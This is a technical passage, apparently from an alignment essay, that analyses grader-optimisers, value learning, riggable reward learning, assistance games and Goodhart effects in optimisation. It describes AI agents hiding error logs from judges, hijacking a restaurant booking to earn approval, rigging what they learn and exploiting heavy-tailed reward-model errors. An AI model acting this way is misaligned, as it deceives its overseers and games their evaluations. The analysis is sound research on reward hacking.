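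When Wei Dai asked how the mother could make her son care about hard work, Turner answered that some people do care about it, so such minds are possible. He guessed that she could give her son M&Ms and praise at the right moments and show him films with hard-working heroes. This is evidence, but it comes from people, who have human-level intelligence, can barely alter their own minds, and grow up among other people.

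To make progress, Shah proposed that someone tell a story in which a grader-optimiser causes a bad outcome in the world, and he would try to match it with an equally likely story about a value-holder. In his own example, Bob the AI works out how to hack his brain so that he feels as if he has lots of diamonds. In the matching story, Bob's training rewarded him when he saw diamonds, so he came to value the sight of them, and he later hacked his brain to see them everywhere. Both stories are coherent and end with Bob hacking his brain, but they can't establish that the two are equally likely.

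## Formal models of agents that learn what to value

Turner and Shah argued at length without an exact definition of the two agents they were comparing. On paper the definitions are short. Let $p$ be a plan, $J(p)$ the judgement an evaluator would give it, $V(p)$ its true value, and $D$ the judgements people have already made. A grader-optimiser chooses

$$p_G = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(p)\big]$$

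while an agent that does value learning chooses

$$p_V = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}\big[V(p) \mid D\big]$$

The second agent gains nothing from a plan that would raise a future judgement without improving anything else.

To get from $D$ to beliefs about value, the second agent uses Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis $v$ about what people value,

$$P(v \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid v)\,P(v)$$

Here $P(v)$ is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and $P(D \mid v)$ is how likely people with those values would be to give exactly these judgements. The second factor, called a *human model*, contains everything the agent assumes about how people see, reason and make mistakes when they judge.

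### Two plans and a fallible judge

Suppose plan A does honest work. Its value is 8, and the judge scores it 8. Plan B fakes its result, so its value is 0, but the judge scores it 10. The grader-optimiser chooses B because the judge scores it higher.

What the value learner does depends on its human model. Say another system proposed plan B and the value learner can't check it directly. It believes that 5% of such plans are fakes, that an honest one deserves and gets a 10 one time in ten, and that a fake gets a 10 with probability $f$. Once it sees the 10, it calculates

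$$P(\text{fake} \mid 10) = \frac{0.05 f}{0.05 f + 0.95 \times 0.1}$$

If the value learner thinks fakes always fool the judge ($f = 1$), it puts the probability of a fake at about 34%, values plan B at about 6.6 in expectation, and chooses plan A. If it thinks the judge catches nine fakes out of ten ($f = 0.1$), the probability is 5%, so it values B at 9.5 and chooses B. If it assumes that judges are always accurate, it values B at the full 10 and behaves just like the grader-optimiser. It switches from A to B when $f$ falls below about 0.48.

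The objective, the ratings and the share of fakes were the same each time, and only the assumption about the judge changed. The protection that value learning offers therefore comes from the model of human error.

An agent that came up with B itself would know it was a fake, but it still couldn't tell from the ratings what people value. People might value real results, in which case the judge made a mistake, or they might value results that look like this one, in which case the judge was right. Both hypotheses predict an 8 for A and a 10 for B, so more ratings of the same sort won't show which is right. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that a learner can't work out both what people value and how they choose without further assumptions, so someone has to supply part of the human model.

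### When the agent can steer what it learns

Daniel Dewey defined a general agent of this kind in 2011 and called it a value learner. As *value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it from what it does and sees. It considers every possible future history $h$ and scores each one by the utility functions it would believe in if that future came about:

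$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The essay's example is a drone that can bring someone a sandwich at work or at home. When the drone evaluates a future in which it finds her at home, it makes sense to use the wishes it would then attribute to her. But $P(U \mid h)$ depends on the history $h$, which the drone's actions partly determine. The formula therefore gives the drone a reason to take any actions that would leave it believing in a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

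Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that an agent learning new values already has some, and its existing values affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to manipulate the process. Ordinary learning about facts doesn't have this problem.

Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) distinguishes two problems. In the easier one, which Byrnes borrowed for his approval-directed agent, an agent might edit its own utility function, and the remedy is to score plans by the present function. In the harder one, the agent has to learn the function from a human. It has only a pointer to her preferences, and its actions can change them. For example, a cleaning robot that persuades its owner to like dust has satisfied the preferences she now has. Scoring plans by the present function doesn't prevent this if that function is "whatever she turns out to want".

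Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out what such an agent would do. Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career is right and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who wants to be a banker values success in that career at 10, while a child who wants to be a doctor values success at only 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking teaches the child nothing. Choosing which parent to ask is then choosing a goal, so the child asks the mother because her answer makes the higher reward available.

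Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. Yet asking her was the worse action by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change what it expects to learn on average. They prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards makes the agent accept a guaranteed loss on every reward function it is considering.

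Not being riggable is still too weak a condition. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the rewards but not the sides. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the average over the two is unchanged. But the agent will press the switch, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

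The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent can only discover those facts. For example, if both parents always agree, the child will learn the same fact from either one.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, with a pile of money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent believed this. But its official goal stayed half banker and half doctor as long as it asked neither parent, so it learned to avoid them and go straight for the money. This scored 4.9 by its official goal but −0.1 by the doctor's standard. An agent with an uninfluenceable version of the same learning process fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

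The uninfluenceable version uses a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. But if it is told to maximise the reward someone *would* have written had the agent never been switched on, its own note is no evidence of what that reward would have been.

Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while the agent is running will be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a drawback because people who aren't sure they have specified the right thing would usually like to be able to change it later.

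### Assistance games

Another approach models the human as a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. At the start, a parameter $\theta$, which specifies what the human values, is drawn at random. Both players know the probability distribution it is drawn from, but only the human sees $\theta$. They then act in the same world, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state of the world, both their actions and $\theta$.

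A robot in this game gains nothing by convincing the human that a dirty room is clean, because the reward depends on the room itself. It also can't rig what it learns, because $\theta$ never changes. The robot has a motive to ask and observe, and the human has a motive to teach, although nobody programmed either behaviour. The robot doesn't copy the human's desires, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, its goal is for her to have coffee.

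In one of their examples, each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that sees her do this, and assumes she is acting as she would alone, learns only that $\theta$ is above one half. If it began with no idea of $\theta$, its average guess is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

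The human doesn't teach best by doing what would be best if she were acting alone. If a robot that expects to be taught sees her make two paperclips, it should conclude that $\theta$ is above about 0.55, because with a weaker preference she would have made one of each. The same action supports different conclusions under different models of the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, in which the robot's update depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done with other values.

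Solving such games is hard, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it easier by proving that the best joint strategy needs to track only the state of the world and the robot's current belief about $\theta$. Most early work used small grids and around ten possible values of $\theta$ or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about $10^{400}$ possible goals. When the two players play repeatedly, the efficient methods in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) achieve, in the long run, about 63% of the best joint strategy's reward. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few experts expect.

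More computing power won't help with Demski's harder case, because the game rules it out by assuming that nothing the robot does can alter $\theta$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a related complaint in *Embedded Agency* about traditional models of rational action, which treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. But the owner's preferences are in her brain, which a robot can affect by talking to her. If the robot talks her into liking dust, the game's rules require it to treat her new behaviour as evidence that she liked dust all along.

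### Judges who see only part of what happened

The usual way of training on human comparisons also includes an implicit model of the human. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats annotators as knowing what they are judging but choosing with a little noise. Dragan (2023), in *Optimized Misalignment*, calls this model of people as noisily rational "completely wrong", though sometimes useful.

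Lang and colleagues keep the formula but limit what the judge can see. The agent produces a sequence of events $s$ with true value $G(s)$. The judge uses partial observations to form a belief about what probably happened, then rates the sequence by its expected value under that belief, the apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$. They prove that when each sequence always produces the same observations, standard training on unlimited comparisons recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ and therefore favours whatever looks best to the judge.

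In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then a second package called CUDA. It can add a command that sends error messages where nobody will read them. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge can't tell whether the assistant skipped that step or tried, failed and hid the errors. A judge who isn't suspicious enough will prefer that log to one with a visible error, so the assistant learns to hide errors. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives a more everyday version. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up.

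Lang and colleagues have a theorem about all such cases, and its proof is short. Split the judge's error into the average overestimate $\bar{E}^+$ and the average underestimate $\bar{E}^-$. For any way of behaving $\pi$, with average true value $J(\pi)$ and average apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

If the behaviour that looks best and the behaviour that is best are each not best by the other's standard, the first has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$. The left side is therefore larger for the first, and the right side must be too. This means the judge overestimates the first behaviour more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*. Plan B is an example, with an overestimate of 10. They call reduced underestimation *overjustification*, in which the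 agent does worse work to show the judge that it is working.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained both with a childhood chore in his interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A boy who would rather be playing can sweep the dirt under the couch, or he can clean properly but keep carrying his broom through the living room, where his parents are trying to watch television. Emmons said the definitions deliberately make no claim about what goes on inside the agent. It could have learned to hide errors by trial and error, with no concept of a judge.

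An obvious remedy is to tell the learner what the judge could see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where the standard method had failed. It found the best behaviour in three, one of which they attributed to luck. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only an average of the two outcomes' values. A learner could assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low one to ordinary success, and still predict every rating perfectly.

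### How wrong the human model can be

Any model of a human will be somewhat wrong, and two results about the effects of such errors seem to conflict. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the values being inferred, sufficiently small errors in the judge's assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Dragan reports that a tiny error in the wrong place can have a catastrophic effect on the learned reward.

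A small calculation shows that both can be right. Suppose honest success is worth 8 more than faked success, and the judge sees one of two very similar logs. After the first log she thinks the success is honest with probability 51%, and after the second with probability 49%. Her ratings then differ by $0.02 \times 8 = 0.16$. To recover the 8, the learner has to divide 0.16 by the difference it assumes between her two probabilities. If it assumes 52% and 48%, it gets $0.16 / 0.04 = 4$. If it assumes 49% and 51%, an error of two percentage points in each, it divides by −0.02 and concludes that *faked* success is worth 8 more.

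If the judge's beliefs had been 90% and 10%, the same two-point error would hardly have mattered. The bound that Lang and colleagues prove contains a factor that grows without limit as outcomes become harder for the judge to tell apart, and those are the outcomes a faker would aim for. Dragan's talk mentions a more hopeful result, that a better human model guarantees a better reward model if the probabilities of people's choices are log-concave in the reward parameters, which represent their values. She thinks people probably don't quite meet this condition.

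Specifying a judge's beliefs about every detail of a long log isn't realistic, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling only the features people care about, such as whether a proof is correct or a hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment they cite, evaluators watching a simulated robot hand on video sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learner that knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré also show that the model needn't be exact, as long as it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and itself leaves no ambiguity. Their idea of building such a model from a large AI model's internal features is still only a proposal.

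### Rewards that mistake means for ends

A learner can also go badly wrong when the judge sees everything and nobody fakes anything. Marklund and colleagues, whose worry about rewarding means as if they were ends came up earlier, show this with a world of three states. In the common state nothing happens, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. A successful attempt takes the agent to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 unit of reward for each step it spends there. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of $M$, and then return to the common state.

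With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. A learned reward might give the stepping stone 5 points instead of −1 because people associate it with the goal. Going round would then earn about 1.03 learned points per step, while staying on the stepping stone would earn 5. The agent would stay there permanently and get a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world.

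They prove that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. However small the share of "leads to good things" in the learned reward, the agent ends up with the worst result once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

Standard preference learning can produce this mixture. When people compare two short clips, they consider where each one is heading, but the usual formula assumes that they add up only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the *expected future* reward of each state, up to a constant. The learned reward therefore doesn't separate the end from the means to it. In a 2018 experiment they cite, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

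A value learner with the same wrong formula for $P(D \mid v)$ would reach the same conclusion, and more data would only make it more confident. Like Shah's almost-value-child, it would sincerely pursue the wrong thing. The theorem covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends less neatly. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps setting a patient the same easy exercise and never cures them. They accept that a well-meaning company would notice and fix this, but they worry that it would then have to keep finding more such cases.

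*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes a more general remedy. Just as people explain an action by the value it serves, a learner could explain some values by the more basic values they serve. It could then predict that an owner who values a running vacuum cleaner won't want it running on a clean floor. This improves the learner's model of the human, but only if those explanations are right.

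### If value is what an idealised judge would say

So far $V$ and $J$ have differed. Some proposals, such as Christiano's version of indirect normativity, define value as the verdict of an idealised judge, $J^*(p)$, so that $V = J^*$. Under both objectives, the agent then maximises the expected value of $J^*$, so in theory the objectives no longer differ.

This is harmless if the judge is good enough. Lang and colleagues note that if a judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the world, apparent and true value would be equal on average, even if the judge never watched anything. Such a judge would give plan B a 0, and both agents would take plan A. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

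But suppose the description of a plan C, which the designers value at 0, contains an argument that would mislead even the idealised judge into rating it 12. The grader-optimiser chooses C, and so does a value learner that defines value as the idealised judge's verdict, $J^*$. Value learning corrects for differences between judgement and value, but under this definition there are none. Designers could instead treat $J^*$ as very strong evidence of value, but they would then need to model the errors of a judge they have never observed.

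Even under the definition, the agents still differ in one practical way. Every agent has access only to a learned estimate of $J^*$, so Foster's distinction still applies. An agent that wants $J^*$ itself to be high, and not just the estimate, has a reason to distrust the estimate in unfamiliar situations.

How much is left for a clever plan to exploit also depends on what the idealised judge has to do. If she reads descriptions that the agent wrote, the agent controls what goes into her head. Lang and Forré's equations suggest a safer division of labour. They write the value of a sequence of events $\xi$ as

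$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega$$

where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how far feature $\omega$ is really present, even if no human could tell, and $R_\omega$ is how much the person cares about it. This idealises the judge's knowledge of the facts but leaves her priorities as they are. Plan B scores 0 because it contains no real result, and a persuasive description of B makes no difference, since nobody rates the description.

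This requires assuming that she already has a fixed weight for every feature that matters. Shah wanted to keep evaluators for situations where people don't yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires. In that case, reflection would have to change the weights or create new ones, and the agent could again gain by influencing the reflection.

### What a trained network doesn't come with

In all of these models, the designer writes the objective into the agent. The value learner is given a list of hypotheses, a probability for each, and a rule that uses them to choose actions. Nobody builds these parts into a network trained on human comparisons. The network may have learned a good deal about what people want and how they make mistakes, but no theorem about these models implies that it uses this knowledge to choose its actions. The theorems about optimal behaviour also assume unlimited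 data and a perfect search, and real training falls far short of both.

Dragan's worry about this changed as language models improved. Around 2015, she worried that a robot told to tidy a room would knock down a house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. By 2024, she could get the right answer by asking Google's Gemini. She was now concerned that developers had no way to extract this knowledge and use it as the system's objective, so they kept training against a separate reward model learned from feedback.

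Simply asking the model what people want seemed promising to her but not yet reliable. In her example, someone asks a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness were very costly to bring about. The model said no when it had to explain its answer, on the grounds that the happiness would be fake, but it said yes when it had to answer only yes or no.

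## Mathematical results on choosing by an imperfect estimate

Every agent described so far, whatever it aims at, compares plans by a number that is partly wrong. For a grader-optimiser the number is an expected grade, and for a value learner it is an expected value. Several theorems deal with what happens next, when the agent picks the plan with the best number. Most of them need only a plan's true value $V$ and the error $X$ in its estimate. The agent sees the sum of the two, the score:

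$$U = V + X$$

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates the effect with three options that are all worth 0. Each gets an independent estimate that is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. Picking the highest estimate introduces a bias because an option is more likely to come out on top if its error is positive. With 30 options the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

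The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. Here are the figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The last column comes from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), in which Smith and Winkler fixed an error in their simulation. Their original figure for a gap of 1 was 0.22, which was too low, so the curse shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than they first thought.

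Suppose a planner scores 1,000 plans, and each score is the plan's value plus an error, where value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best score averages $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$.

To see how much of that is value, suppose a plan has score $u$. Value and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so their expected sizes given $u$ must be equal. They also have to add up to $u$, so each is $u/2$. The winning plan is therefore worth about 2.3 on average, and the other 2.3 is error. If the two have different spreads, the general formula for normal distributions is

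$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u$$

With errors three times as large, the best of 1,000 plans scores about 10.2 and is worth only about 1.0.

In this model, searching through more plans finds a better one, though its score also overestimates its value by more. On average, a random plan is worth 0, the best-scoring of 10 is worth 1.1, and the best-scoring of a million is worth 3.4, although its score is 6.9. So the optimiser's curse alone doesn't show that hard optimisation is harmful.

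### Correcting for the error

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, a distribution for what the true values were likely to be before anyone estimated them. In the example with 1,000 plans, the planner would halve every score. This removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice, because the plans stay in the same order.

The choice can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. For each estimate, someone rolled two dice, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the true number. The first box is labelled 50, and its dice had only one side, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine boxes used 20-sided dice, and the highest of their estimates is 60, but all nine hold 45 coins.

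The difference between two 20-sided dice has a standard deviation of about 8. Suppose a chooser's prior is that boxes hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. If we treat the dice noise as normal, the chooser should lower the estimate of 60 to about 49 and take the certain 50 coins. A second chooser whose prior has a standard deviation of 10 should lower it only to about 54, and so takes a box that holds 45 coins. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and they choose differently only because their priors differ.

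Sometimes the options themselves help to set the prior. The nine printed numbers have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce about 67, so the true contents can't vary much. Estimating the prior from the nine boxes again lowers the 60 to about 49. Smith and Winkler used this approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and so did a similar paper a year later, as a co-author recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). But it works here because there are nine boxes of the same kind and the size of the dice is printed on each. An agent considering an unprecedented plan has no set of similar plans to compare and doesn't know how large the error in its estimate is likely to be.

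In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski retracted his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the ordinary statistical form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it hard. A Bayesian agent never expects to be disappointed under its own prior, but it can be disappointed repeatedly if the truth isn't among its hypotheses. A good record of past estimates and their outcomes helps, because an agent that has usually found options scored at 9 to be worth 6 can mark down the next 9. The record helps much less with extreme scores, which the agent has rarely seen. The *AISC team report*, from a project on softer forms of optimisation, adds that the best actions usually lie outside the region where designers have much data about true value, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior beliefs about how reliable the score is.

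Demski also doubted that uncertainty about values makes hard optimisation safe. Suppose a value learner gives 40% probability to the correct account of human values and 60% to a wrong one. A new plan lowers the value from 10 to 0 under the correct account and raises it from 10 to 20 under the wrong one. The expected value rises from 10 to 12, so the agent adopts a plan that destroys everything people care about. One reply was that human values may involve steep losses when something essential is missing. If the correct account assigned the new plan −100 instead of 0, the expected value would be −28 and the agent would reject it. Such steep losses protect people only if the agent's hypotheses include them.

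### When harder selection gains nothing

So far the errors have been normal, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outlook is much worse for *heavy-tailed* errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that for every $t > 0$

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty$$

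A very high score could come from high value, high error or some of each. If value and error are both normally distributed, the most likely explanation is some of each, because two moderately unusual events are more probable than one extremely unusual one. If error is heavy-tailed and value is light-tailed, the most likely explanation is a huge error and an ordinary value.

If the value is still standard normal but the error follows a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, plans that score at least 10 are worth about 0.3 on average, compared with about 5 when the error is normal. At a threshold of 100, the figures are about 0.03 and 50. Moderate selection still helps with heavy-tailed error, but harder selection loses that gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected value returns to that of a random plan as the threshold rises, provided that value and error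 are independent and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the expected value instead grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure is critical.

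Heavy tails also defeat the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving output $x$, and $P(x)$ is the trained model's.

Suppose the starting model's outputs score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new model behaves the same way, except that one output in 1,000 scores above 10,000. Those rare outputs add at least 10 to the average score, and the new model's KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.02. If one output in 100,000 scores above a million instead, the rare outputs still add at least 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If the starting model's probability of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the first change would give a divergence of about 10, as much as it adds to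 the average score.

The new model gives nearly the same outputs as the old one, so its average value hardly changes if value is light-tailed. Its score can therefore be arbitrarily high with almost no penalty and no real improvement. But if the error is light-tailed and independent, weakening the penalty enough makes the average value arbitrarily high.

This shows that useless high-scoring models exist, but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce other models. A limit on the score would rule the useless ones out. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. When they searched for token sequences that the larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored highly, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by more than 13 and the average reward by less than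 0.03. But they searched only a few of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

The assumption that error is independent of value matters as much as the assumption about tails. Kwa and colleagues consider a case in which value is standard normal and the evaluator's errors are normal with a variance of 4 for plans worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all other plans. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. But nearly all the very high scores go to mediocre plans that the evaluator overrates, so selection can't raise the expected value above 1, no matter how strict it is.

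### Proxies that can't turn against the goal

Designers might hope for a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, that is safe however hard an agent optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. They compare policies, which are complete ways of behaving, by their *return*, the total reward they can expect. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the two rank in opposite orders:

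$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable, and a step that raises the proxy return can never lower the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it leaves out the kitchen. You can check this by comparing all eight sets of rooms.

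This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another cleans both the attic and the kitchen 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The second has the higher true return (1.8 against 1) but the lower proxy return (0.9 against 1), so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or equivalent to the true reward. The proof is simplest for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. If a proxy and a true reward form an unhackable pair, they must share a best policy and a worst policy, and the agent can choose any lottery between these two. Any third policy has the same true return as the lottery that gives the best policy some probability $\alpha$, and the same proxy return as the one that gives it some probability $\beta$. If $\alpha$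 is smaller than $\beta$, a lottery with a probability halfway between them has a higher true return than the third policy but a lower proxy return, so the pair is hackable. If $\alpha$ is larger, the same argument works in reverse. An unhackable pair must therefore have $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies the same way.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help. But when an agent has only finitely many policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

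Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very demanding. A proxy counts as hackable if it underrates a very good policy, even one the agent would never have found. In their example, a robot is learning to wash dishes, and there is no need to worry that it will miss a chance to solve climate change.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a more practical definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and call it hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true return than the base policy had. By this definition, the planner with normal errors isn't hacking its proxy, since its plan is worth 2.3 and a random one is worth 0. Hard selection under heavy-tailed, independent error isn't hacking either, because it neither gains nor loses anything. Selection causes a loss only if the plans with the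 largest errors are worse than ordinary ones, as the schoolboy's blackboard scribbles were.

### How far search can mislead an agent

Low average error on training data doesn't rule out a large loss when an agent picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose an evaluator is exactly right about 999,999 plans, the best of which is worth 10, and gives a score of 20 to one further plan that is worth nothing. Its average error is only 0.00002, but the agent picks the worthless plan, so its *regret*, the value it loses by not choosing the best plan, is 10. The average weights each plan by how common it is in the data, whereas the agent picks the highest-scoring plan however rare it is.

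Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, therefore measure the error on the plans that a search actually proposes. Suppose it proposes $N$ plans. An agent with no evaluator would choose each with probability $1/N$. An agent with an evaluator chooses plan $i$ with probability $w_i/N$, where the weights $w_i$ average 1. The apparent gain from using the evaluator, $\hat\Delta$, and the true gain, $\Delta$, are

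$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,U_i, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,V_i$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the errors. Because the terms $w_i - 1$ add up to zero, subtracting the average error $\bar X$ from every $X_i$ changes nothing:

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)(X_i - \bar X)$$

This is the average product of two lists of numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't be larger than the root mean square of one list times the root mean square of the other. So

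$$|\hat\Delta - \Delta| \le \sigma_X\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

where $\sigma_X$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the error over the proposals and $s$ measures how far the agent has moved from choosing at random. An error that raises every plan's score equally does no harm. An agent that ignores the evaluator has $s = 0$, and one that always takes the top plan has $s = \sqrt{N-1}$. No smaller bound holds in general, because the error could be largest for exactly the plans that get extra weight.

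The true gain is therefore at least $\hat\Delta - \sigma_X s$. The same inequality applied to the scores shows that $\hat\Delta$ is at most $\sigma_U s$, where $\sigma_U$ is the spread of the scores. So some amount of search has a guaranteed gain if the errors are less spread out than the scores. Otherwise, knowing only the spread of the errors isn't enough to guarantee any gain, and the safest choice is not to search. Comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores, and with the best choice of scale, the condition for a guaranteed gain is that scores and true values correlate positively over the proposals.

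In the example with 1,000 plans, some search is safe because the scores have a spread of 1.41 and the errors a spread of 1. But if the agent takes the top plan, the apparent gain is 4.6 and $s$ is about 31.6, so the bound guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 27. If the agent instead gives each plan extra weight in proportion to its score, as far as possible without making any weight negative, $s$ is about 0.31 and the apparent gain is 0.44, of which at least 0.13 is certain to be real.

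The guarantee for taking the top plan gets worse as the number of plans grows. With normal scores, the best score rises only about as fast as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$, while the worst-case error rises as $\sqrt{N}$. If the errors are independent and normal, though, taking the top plan gains 2.3 on average, far more than the cautious rule does. The cautious rule protects an agent that doesn't know whether its errors are independent and normal.

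Using the bound requires knowing how large the errors are on the proposals, which ordinary accuracy checks don't measure. In one of Bakshi and Bose's robot tests, an evaluator got 88% of held-out comparisons right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true value on the planner's proposals. A person can compare some of the proposals directly, but if that person makes the same mistakes as the evaluator, the evaluator will look more reliable than it is.

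### Errors that speed up learning

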